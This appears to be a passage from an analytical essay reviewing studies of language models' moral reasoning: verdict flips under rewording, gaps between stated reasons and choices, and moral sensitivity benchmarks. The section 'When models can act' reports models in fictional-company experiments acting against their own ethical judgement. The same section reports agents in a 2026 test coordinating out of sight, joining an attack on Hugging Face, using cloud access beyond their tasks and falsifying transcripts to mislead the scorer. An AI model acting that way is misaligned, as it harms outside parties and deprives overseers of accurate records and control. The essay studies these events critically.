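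But readers may also learn something about the case from the viewpoint. If Ruth describes the evening herself, we expect her to leave out whatever makes her look bad, and we allow for it. If the account calls her "the main person", it could come from someone who has heard both sides, and we may reasonably trust it more. Readers can also infer from the forum's own question, "Am I the asshole?", that the poster has doubts and wants strangers to judge, so taking it out removes a clue as well as some jargon. The models also received differently worded instructions to suit each version, so part of the effect may have come from the instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that the third-person version is the poster's own account, reworded. If the verdicts still changed, the wording alone would be the likely cause.

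The persuasive remarks show that models can be more likely to blame a narrator who seems sure of himself. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people had blamed him raised it by 4.3 points. A person might well react the same way, because the man's confidence suggests that he has not considered his girlfriend's point of view, though that is weak evidence for changing a verdict.

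### The format of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found their largest effects when they kept the story the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. In one format the model gave its verdict and then explained it, and in another it explained first. A third format moved the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. On average, the verdicts from two formats matched only 67.6% of the time.

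That figure does not describe ordinary posts. The researchers chose their 1,200 test items so that each of the four main verdicts made up a quarter of them, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Verdicts against the other party were also by far the most stable, so a random sample of posts would have produced higher agreement. The comparison between formats is still striking, because the story did not change.

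In a fourth format, the closest to how people use chatbots, the models saw only the post, with no request for a verdict. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to state a verdict first, and gave no verdict in 21%. Mostly they offered support and practical advice. Another AI model had to translate these replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on the exact verdict only two thirds of the time, so some of the difference comes from labelling. But they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, and the drop is too large for labelling alone to explain. The same model can judge people harshly in an experiment and sympathize with them in conversation, and few of its users will see the harsh judgments.

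Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same 1,200 items.

### Flips in borderline cases

The flip rate varied with the model's original verdict. Edits changed 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault, 51% of verdicts that everyone was, 30% of verdicts against the narrator and 9% of verdicts against the other party. Models also flipped more on posts where identical runs had already produced different verdicts. The correlation between the two kinds of inconsistency ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

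This is what we would expect if the models were weighing considerations. If Ruth's brother loses a night's pay and her friend could have taken a taxi, the reasons strongly favor one side, and a slight change in wording should not change the answer. If the friend was stranded late at night and the brother would have lost only an hour's pay, almost anything might change it. People are also less reliable about close cases. Demberg's largest model fits this pattern, with stable answers about saving more lives and unstable ones about men and women.

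A sceptic has two replies. The first is that a judge who weighs reasons would notice that a case was close and say so, rather than give a firm verdict one day and the opposite the next. This is a good criticism of the models, but it partly depends on the experiment's requirement that they give a verdict. The second is that verdicts against the other party are the most common on this forum, so any disturbance would tend to push a model back towards them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva agree that the direction of the flips reflects these base rates. This would explain why the rare verdicts change easily, even if the models weighed no reasons.

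A model can change its verdict and still blame the narrator, for example by first blaming everyone and then only the narrator. The narrator's own guilt or innocence changed in 58% of flips overall, but in 28% of GPT-4.1's flips and 78% of Qwen 2.5's. Two models with similar flip rates could therefore differ greatly in how much their flips mattered to the person asking.

The 24.3% figure measures how much the models depend on viewpoint. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't say whether people depend on it less.

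### An irrelevant bad mood

Psychologists have claimed that people's moral behaviour depends on trivial circumstances. In a 1997 experiment, shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells such as cinnamon rolls, and in a 1975 experiment, people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and put one in front of each moral question. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. They left out events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

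Their main set of questions offers two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. For cases in which one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it, they calculated

score = p(follows the rule) ÷ (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

They took these probabilities directly from the model and averaged them over both orders of the options. This avoids the noise floor problem because it measures how likely the model is to choose each option, rather than recording one random answer.

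The study's headline finding is that irrelevant stories can shift a model's moral judgement by over 30%, even in clear cases. Only one of the four models, the very small Llama 3.2 3B, shifted that much. All the stories lowered its score, including the pleasant and neutral ones. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant story lowered any model's score by at most a little over 10%. So at least half of the 30% came from putting any unrelated story in front of the question, and the mood of the story explains the rest. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, showed no significant shift on two of the three question sets, both of which asked it to judge other people's conduct. Pictures had much weaker effects than stories.

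In most of the models, unpleasant stories made rule-breaking more likely and harsh judgements of other people more common. Shaw and colleagues suggest that human writing may often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour, so a model that predicts text would predict that someone who has just smelled something foul will behave worse. If so, the models are answering a question about what a person ought to do by predicting what he would do, which is close to what sceptics suspect. Post-training should remove this confusion. The result for GPT-4.1 suggests that it mostly does in larger models, but the researchers found no consistent benefit in the small ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, but letting them reason first reduced the effect.

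The researchers did not test people themselves, and critics dispute whether some of the older experiments on people were sound. If those experiments were sound, people are sensitive to wording too, so the sceptic can't treat this weakness as a sign that models lack moral understanding.

### Training a model to be consistent

Would training a model to stop flipping improve its moral judgement? In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a version of this question at Google DeepMind with Gemma 4 4B, a small open model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the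 ones it preferred. The model judged each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed, the pair counted as a tie.

The researchers then tested the trained model on the hard cases from the question set that Shaw and colleagues also used. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. Part of this drop may come from less random variation in the verdicts. The tests involved some chance, and a model that has learned to commit firmly to a verdict will disagree with itself less often whether or not the order changes.

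Its other judgements did not improve. On ELEPHANT's flipped posts, it cleared both sides of the same quarrel in 45.3% of pairs before training and 44.0% afterwards, a difference too small to matter. It accepted the assumptions in a user's question in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%. On a five-choice test of identifying a fable's moral, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its style changed more than its judgement. After training, it used words such as "must" and "should" much more often and hedged far less when people asked for advice.

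The same model was even more consistent without any training when the researchers put four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Reversing the options changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases, and it cleared both sides in 26.8% of pairs. But it accepted the user's assumptions in 29% of replies, and it declared 32 of 587 clear cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the examples.

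The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once, so larger models might respond differently. But the result does not depend on anything surprising about Gemma. The order of two options and the identity of the person asking are both irrelevant, and a model can learn to ignore one while still being swayed by the other. A low flip rate on one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

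## Whether the reasons a model gives govern its verdicts and actions

A model can give the same verdict every time and still misdescribe what led to it. Suppose a chatbot always condemns Ruth for keeping her brother's car, and always explains that he was relying on her promise to return it. The promise may have led the chatbot to condemn her, or the chatbot may condemn almost anyone who annoys a relative and mention the promise because people who write such verdicts usually do. If moral talk is only a style that models have learned, we should expect their explanations to often misdescribe what led to their verdicts, and their stated principles to be a poor guide to what they do when they can act.

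### Lofty reasons for every dilemma

Kohlberg thought that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. At the lowest two they think about punishment and self-interest, at the middle two about other people's expectations and society's rules, and at the highest two about rights and universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested its 13 models on six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's famous one, in which Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Each model answered each dilemma three times without further instructions, three times after being told to reason step by step, and three times in the role of a moral philosopher. An AI judge then assigned every answer to a stage.

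The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, and Stage 4 accounted for 10%. The researchers estimate that only about 20% of people's reasoning belongs to the two highest stages and half belongs to Stage 4. No model averaged below 5, and the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average was 5.61 when models played a philosopher, compared with 5.20 otherwise, but the difference could be due to chance. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. The researchers infer that the models are not reasoning about the dilemmas at all, because their answers would change with the problem if they were responding to it.

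But although the style of the answers stayed the same, the choices depended on the dilemma. According to the paper's appendix, the models almost always favoured breaking the rule in the trolley problem and in the cases about stolen food and a broken promise. They almost always favoured following it in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and they were divided over Heinz. A philosopher who thinks about everything in terms of rights would also be placed in the same stage every time, and we would not conclude that she ignores the details of a case.

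The contrast with people is also rougher than the percentages suggest. The dilemmas are so well known that the models' training data certainly included discussions of them, including textbook answers at Kohlberg's highest stages. Three different AI judges gave similar average scores, between 5.35 and 5.47, but all three had gone through post-training themselves and might all favor high-minded language. Nobody compared their scores with those of human judges. The human percentages are round estimates, and the paper cites the Moral Machine experiment for its human baseline, but that experiment recorded whom people would spare, not how they justified it. The paper also reports that 10% of the models' answers were at Stage 4, while a chart in its appendix shows such answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all answers. The gap is so large that the models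 probably do sound loftier than most people, but how much loftier is uncertain.

The paper's most direct evidence about reasons and verdicts is what it calls moral decoupling, in which a model gives a high-stage justification for a lower-stage choice. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B did this most, and the large models with extra training in reasoning did it least. In most models, though, reasons and choices went together. The researchers measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, and got 0.61 overall.

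Some of the mismatches were also probably not real. Kohlberg sorted people by their reasons, and someone at any stage could say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he should not. In the paper's charts, however, breaking the rule counts as the choice that principled reasoning should lead to. If a model says that the doctor should tell his patient the truth because she has a right to decide how to spend her last months, it has followed a rule for a principled reason, which is coherent.

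The researchers say that behaviour alone cannot show whether models reason about morality, and that their hypothesis would need evidence from inside the models. They also suggest a better experiment that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds more principled is wrong. For example, a man might appeal to freedom of expression to defend reading out his sister's diary at her wedding. A model that had learned only the rhetoric would tend to take his side.

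### Reasons before a verdict and after it

If a model's reasons produce its verdicts, it might matter whether the model states the reasons before the verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested this with 640 cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. In half of the experiment, the models reasoned step by step and then chose, and in the other half they chose and then explained. An AI judge labelled the reasons using a list of 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, concerning outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, concerning duties, rights or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

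On average, about 53% of the models' reasons concerned outcomes when they reasoned before choosing, compared with about 62% when they explained their choices afterwards. The paper's abstract describes reasoning beforehand as favouring duties, but 53% is an almost even split. The order also affected the choices. The researchers scored how often the models saved the larger group when the groups were unequal, from 0 for never to 1 for always, and the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first.

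Samway and her co-authors suggest that a model which has to choose immediately relies on associations with kinds of people, then constructs a justification from outcomes. For instance, it might save one doctor rather than five criminals, then mention all the patients the doctor will treat. We would expect this if the model's explanations played no part in its choices. But part of the difference between the reasons a model gives before choosing and those it gives afterwards has a more innocent explanation. People consider both sides while deciding and defend one side once they have decided, so a judge's notes during a trial would also differ from her published judgment. The models also often chose differently when they reasoned first, so we should expect their reasons to differ too.

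Comparing models is more informative. Models that often mentioned the number of lives also tended to save the larger group, and reasons generally predicted a model's choices much better when the model gave them before choosing. So reasoning given before a verdict seems to be a better guide to it than a later explanation. But these correlations are across models rather than within a single model's answers, so they can't show that a particular reason led to a particular choice, and the researchers say that they cannot establish causes.

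Samway and colleagues also compared four open models before and after developers trained them on people's preferences. All four became more likely to save the larger group, but the reasons given by the three largest models shifted from outcomes towards duties. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that training can change what a model says independently of what it decides, because the researchers count the idea that all lives are equally valuable as a duty. Models that cited this idea often were also more likely to save the larger group, which makes sense because anyone who thinks each life counts equally has a good reason to save five people rather than one. Sorting reasons into outcomes and duties is therefore too crude to show whether a model's reasons fit its choices.

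Experiments on other subjects have compared models' written reasoning with the causes of their answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and others showed that a model's step-by-step explanation could systematically misrepresent what had led to its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others found that even models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. A tester can detect this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If a chatbot is more likely to condemn Ruth when she sounds sure of herself, but its reasoning mentions only the promise, it has left out part of the cause. The promise may still have affected its verdict. People also overlook influences on their own judgements, so an incomplete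 explanation is weak evidence of mimicry unless the stated reason made no difference.

### Principles that do not predict judgements

People who say in general that fairness matters a lot also tend to be harsher on cheats. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested whether this was true of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, then among the leading models. They gave each model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 short descriptions of wrongs, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon, and had it rate how wrong each act was. They ran this 100 times in each of two orders and treated every usable run as a different person.

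They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings the questionnaire answers explained. In people the share had been between 17% and 38%, depending on the kind of wrong. In the models it never exceeded about 10%, and was usually less than 8%. A model that put more weight on fairness in the questionnaire did not rate cheating more harshly. Nunes and his colleagues called this hypocrisy, and in 2026 Yu and colleagues still cited the finding as a sign that models' moral representations can be brittle.

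Comparing 100 runs of one model to 100 people is less fair than it looks. People differ in how much they care about fairness, and those differences show up both in the questionnaire and in what they say about cheats. If one woman answered the same questionnaire a hundred times, her answers would vary a little with her mood and attention, but we would not expect these variations to predict how harshly she judged the runner each time. She could have firm principles and still score near zero on this test, as could a model with stable values whose answers varied only by chance. Nunes and his co-authors acknowledge that the analogy between runs and people is imperfect, but their main finding depends on it.

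This objection does not undermine the finding that the order of the two tests affected how consistently GPT-4 answered the questionnaire. Comparing its average answers would have been a better way to find out whether its principles governed its judgements. For instance, researchers could check whether the value it ranked highest in general was also the one whose violation it judged most harshly. They could also give models a reason to differ, as the persona experiments did, and see whether a change in stated values carried over to their judgements of the cases.

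### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values models state with the actions they choose. They asked seven models how far they agreed with each of 56 values, such as honesty, loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic such as work or religion. For each value and setting, they then asked the models to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Each model gave 7,392 pairs of answers (132 × 56).

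The researchers report substantial misalignment between what models say and how they act. They base this mainly on a score that ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the score counts only agreement about the values a model rejected, and the models accepted 70% to 80% of them, so it makes the mismatch seem larger than it was. In plain counts, the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of pairs. If a model rejected a quarter of the values in each task, with no connection between the two, its answers would conflict in

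2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of pairs. For most of the models, then, the stated values did predict the choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably an exception. Almost all of its 1,421 conflicts were cases in which it rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it, so it may simply have preferred the more positive action whatever it had said before.

Some of the conflicts were not real conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, a model agreed with loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, but chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them rather than always support them, as most loyal people would. In another, a model rejected social power at work in India, then chose to delegate tasks, make decisions for a team and hold people to deadlines, which are ordinary parts of a manager's job. An AI model had written the actions, and people from the relevant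 countries judged only 88% of a sample to be correct. Some of the 14% to 19% may therefore be due to flaws in the test material.

The actions were also only descriptions of things the model might do, and choosing one had no consequences. Similarly, someone who picks "I would return the wallet" in a survey is telling us about her values again. We would learn more by leaving a wallet where she can find it and seeing whether she returns it.

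### When models can act

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models played assistants in fictional companies and could act on what they read. Some wrote in their reasoning that an act was unethical and did it anyway. These models judged correctly but acted against their judgement, whereas in the decoupling described in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the reasons and the choice were supposed to be incoherent. Someone who accepts motivational internalism will doubt that the judgement was sincere. But people often do things they know to be wrong, and a model under pressure to reach a goal might resemble a weak-willed person as much as a mimic. The cases show that we can't infer good conduct from good moral reasoning.

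A larger body of evidence comes from a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. A mistake in the test gave many of them impossible tasks, and about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

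According to METR, agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Some of their reasoning about what they were allowed to do concerned conventions they had developed among themselves for putting an action on hold or vetoing it. One agent that had obtained access to an outside cloud service reasoned that there was no hold in force and that nothing on the shared message board forbade using the access elsewhere. METR paraphrases the agent as concluding that it was free to look at what it could reach, but marks that part of the paraphrase as uncertain. The agent had considered whether it was allowed to act, but it relied on the rules of its peers, who had no right to give permission on behalf of the company that owned the service.

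The same rules did influence how the agents behaved toward each other. One noted that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep observing it. Another helped gather information that could benefit only other agents, since its own run would be over by then, and reasoned that this would be altruistic. Agents whose tests had caused false alarms apologised to the rest. If these agents had only learned to talk about cooperation, it would be surprising for the talk to affect their actions so much. They were sensitive to some moral reasons, such as fairness to their partners and respect for an agreement, but much less sensitive to the interests of people outside the group, as human gangs can be.

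The agents' recognition that the attack was out of scope is harder to interpret. An employee may know that a task is outside his job description without thinking it wrong, so this is not clearly a case of judging an act wrong and doing it anyway. At least one agent did react to a moral reason, since it concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and refused to take part. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it. Most of the agents recognised a reason not to join, but it did not move them enough to refuse. That is a serious failure in a system that acts on its own, but it is better evidence about the agents' priorities than about whether they understood the rule.

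This record has limits. OpenAI restricted how many passages of raw reasoning METR could quote, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents being studied wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may not write down everything that influences it, although these agents were remarkably open about cheating.

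### Uniform answers and unstable answers

Sceptics have cited opposite results as evidence of mimicry. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that the stage of a model's moral reasoning hardly changed with the prompt, and took this as a sign that the style was fixed in training. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that models' scores on another test based on Kohlberg's stages fell considerably when the language or the prompt changed. The review interprets this as a sign that the models match the form of good answers instead of reasoning from principle. If both interpretations are right, neither stable nor changed results with a new prompt could have counted in the models' favour.

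MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, another review, has the same difficulty. It describes a 2024 study of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models preferred truth to loyalty in 93% of the relevant cases, and kept to their preferences even when the researchers specified bad consequences. Yet the best models gave consistent answers on only 60% to 80% of dilemmas when the wording changed. The review reasonably doubts the apparent firmness because of this instability. But it also interprets Samway's results as "context-sensitive rationalisation", partly because more capable models appealed more to outcomes when the groups were unequal in size and more to duties when they were equal. A sensible person would answer the same way, because the number of lives is a reason to prefer one group only if the numbers differ.

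A mimic could use the same lofty language everywhere, because its raters liked it, and still change its verdict with the wording, because it has no view of the case. Researchers can therefore cite both uniformity and instability as evidence of mimicry, provided they say beforehand what should stay the same and what should change. For verdicts, they have to decide this in advance to use the tracking and holding rates. A model's general vocabulary could reasonably change or stay the same. Low scores in a language that a model handles badly are evidence about its command of the language. MINT Research mentions that two older models did no better than chance in Hindi on the Kohlberg-type test. A person with a few weeks of Hindi would probably do no better.

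To test whether a model's reasons govern its verdicts, a tester would also need to decide in advance what a stated reason implies about the model's verdicts in other cases. Suppose the tester asks a model for a verdict and its main reason in 100 cases. In Ruth's case, the verdict is that she was wrong, and the reason is that her brother lost a night's pay. The tester then writes two new versions of each case. One removes the fact that the model cited, so that the brother still gets paid. The other removes a relevant fact that it did not cite, such as that the friend could afford a taxi. If the verdict changes in 60 cases when the tester removes the cited fact and in 15 when the tester removes the other, the stated reasons are a good guide to what the verdicts depend on. If it changes in about 30 cases either way, we learn nothing about what the verdicts depend on from the model's choice of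 reason, even if every explanation is persuasive.

A researcher would also have to measure how much the model's answers vary by chance, and put the same cases to people, whose stated reasons are unlikely to be perfect guides either. She should ask for a rating of how wrong the act was as well as a verdict. Suppose Ruth broke a promise and cost her brother his pay, and either would be enough to make her act wrong. Removing one of these reasons would not change the verdict, but a judge who had relied on it should now think the act less bad.

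## Tests of whether models notice what matters morally

In most of the experiments so far, the writer of each case had already decided which facts mattered and left out almost everything else. Someone who asks a chatbot about Ruth might mention the rain, the friend's new coat and an old argument about money along with the promise, and the chatbot would have to work out that the promise matters and the coat doesn't. Functionalists need models to be able to do this, because a system can't respond to a reason it hasn't picked out. Hills requires it too, since she expects someone who knows that Ruth did wrong to be able to give the reasons.

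### Tidy cases and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity. They tested it in two experiments, which they reported in 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. In the first, they gave twelve cases from published collections to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model had five tasks per case: name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and list any further information that would help. Twenty-two people recruited online did the same for three cases each, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

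In one of these cases, a technology reviewer receives a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or protect her relationship with the company. The writer has already named the moral considerations, so nobody has to look for them.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve new cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one, Ethan, a cat rescue volunteer, visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train, and Ethan's height and bisexuality. It also mentions that the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug him, although he is a stranger. Ethan's boss tells him to keep what he saw to himself. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to think of it.

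Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. The table lists the statistically significant differences between a model's answers and the lay people's.

| Task | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Naming relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
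| Weighting them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
| Listing further information | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash better than people |

The numbers are log-odds. If a model's figure is β, the chance that an assessor prefers its answer to the lay person's is

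e^β ÷ (1 + e^β)

A figure of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely to win. Assessors preferred Claude's list of features about 53% of the time on the published cases (+0.14), but about 41% of the time on the new ones (−0.35).

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models because the tests have already done the hardest part, picking out what matters morally. The experiments fit this conclusion, but they can't show that the irrelevant details caused the drop in performance. No model could have seen the new cases in training, and different people answered and assessed them. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in North America, and most in the second lived in Britain. If the models did well on the published cases because they had memorised discussions of them, that would also count against the functionalist, but it would be a different failure from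 being distracted by irrelevant details.

The comparison with people also put the models at a disadvantage. For each case, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but took each model's first answer. They made 35 comparisons with lay people in the second experiment, so we should expect one or two to look significant by chance, and DeepSeek's −0.14 could be one of these. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. Lay people may be as good as philosophers at this, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise a better analysis, in which case we should also doubt their preferences among the models.

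The result is still a problem for anyone who thinks fluent moral advice shows moral sensitivity. It is equally a problem for anyone who thinks next-token prediction rules out moral sensitivity, because GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 named the relevant features of the cluttered cases about as well as people did.

### Adding clutter to the same case

A better way to isolate the effect of clutter is to add it to a case and compare the answers before and after. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, did this with 1,000 short AI-written cases. They put an unrelated story in front of a case, added irrelevant details to it, or placed it after an unrelated conversation. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each version.

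The researchers compared the models' lists of features using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They avoided using an AI judge because it would need the ability they were testing. Two lists with the same meaning would have a similarity score of 1. On average, a model's lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Its lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, which the researchers treated as the floor. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A tiny model included as a check scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the method can detect a failure.

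This is more encouraging than the 2025 result, but the method might miss the failures that matter most. The researchers matched each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other and averaged the scores. Suppose a model lists five features of Ruth's case. When a tester adds clutter, four of them reappear in slightly different words and score 0.9 each, but the model leaves out the brother's shift, and the closest thing to it on the new list scores only 0.6. The average is

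(4 × 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.84

which is well within the range that the researchers report. So a model could have dropped the most important feature of every case and still have scored far above the floor. It would help to compare these scores with the similarity between two lists that a model writes for the same unaltered case.

The researchers also point out that a model that always gave the same vague list would look perfectly stable. Their floor should catch an extreme version of this, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar to each other.

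The cases may have been too easy. The researchers used a dictionary of moral words to reject cases that contained too few of them, and they favoured the clearest examples of each moral foundation. A model could therefore find the relevant features by their vocabulary, even among many irrelevant details. It could not do this with Ethan's story, which has no moral words. Which details are irrelevant is also sometimes debatable, as Shaw and colleagues concede about the emotional stories that the 2026 study borrowed from them.

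### Scoring answers against philosophers' lists

Another approach is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write scoring lists for 1,000 dilemmas. In some of the dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Each list has at least 20 points, and a second expert reviewed it. Some points concern whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations. Others concern whether it reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against one another, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice. The experts gave each point a weight from +3, for something essential, to −3, for a serious fault. An answer earns a positive point by including what it describes and a negative point by avoiding it, and

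score = weight earned ÷ total weight on the list

Suppose the list for Ruth gives +3 for mentioning the promise, +2 for her brother's pay, +1 for the taxi and −3 for advising her to lie to him, for a total weight of 9. An answer that mentions the promise and the taxi, omits the pay and does not suggest lying earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is 78%. A third of the total weight comes from not recommending a lie. In the real lists the negative points carry only about a tenth of the weight, so an empty answer would score about 10%.

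Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the reasoning that models write out before they answer, on 500 of the dilemmas. Across 14 models, this reasoning satisfied 81% of the points about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying considerations and 48% of those about weighing them. These averages follow from the paper's figures for each model, though its text gives somewhat lower ones. In one case, a school was considering an AI chess tutor. GPT-5 mini noticed that pupils who rely on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed this.

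These low figures may be misleading. For most commercial models, Zhu and Lazar had only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary can easily leave considerations out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning satisfied only 32% of the points about identifying considerations, but when they scored the models' final answers, it had the highest score of 13 models, at 75%. Smaller models also often beat larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to satisfy a point.

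We also need to know how well a philosopher would do. Two groups of experts each wrote good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that the lists don't favour one conclusion over the other, but it is unclear how the experts compare with the models. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1, which would put the experts at about 54%, below the 63% to 75% that Zhu and Lazar report for models' final answers. But the formula in the paper runs from −1 to 1, which would put the experts at about 77%, slightly above the models. Either way, the experts fell well short of satisfying every point on lists that other experts had written, so a model's score of 70% is not obviously a failure.

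The AI model GPT-oss-120b decided whether each answer satisfied each point. When the researchers checked its decisions against those of human experts, it scored 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy for the group of answers it judged worst. That is accurate enough to compare averages, but the model could easily be wrong about a particular answer.

### Having models write the lists

Zhu and Lazar think that these scores underestimate what models can do. A friend advising Ruth would not go through twenty considerations, and an answer that did would probably be bad. So they had models write their own scoring lists, and had an AI judge decide whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in some form on a model's list. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the leading models' lists covered between 83.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 89.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the philosophers' points, whereas the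 same models' ordinary answers had scored only about 70%.

The sceptic's best evidence comes from the same experiment. Llama 3.2 3B, with only three billion parameters, covered 81.2%, less than eight points behind Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026. Few people would expect so small a model to understand morality nearly as well. Shaw and colleagues found that putting an unrelated story before a question can shift a model's moral judgement, so a model might list most of what matters in a dilemma and still let something irrelevant change its verdict. List-writing might therefore mostly test whether a model has learned which words go with which kinds of situation. Someone who has read a lot of advice columns knows that a dilemma about medication calls for something about autonomy, risk and the doctor's opinion, even if she has not read the letter carefully.

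We could test this by checking how many of the philosophers' points a model covers with a list it wrote for a different dilemma. Many of the points are general, such as whether an answer explains how it weighed the considerations, and a list for any dilemma would cover them. If the list for the other dilemma covered 70% of the points, a score of 81% would be unimpressive, but if it covered 20%, even the small model would have noticed a good deal about the case.

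The models' lists also contained considerations that the philosophers had missed. In the comparison that produced 5,748 such points from the models and 2,542 from the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar sorted both sets by kind:

| Kind of point | Only on philosophers' lists | Only on models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
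| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
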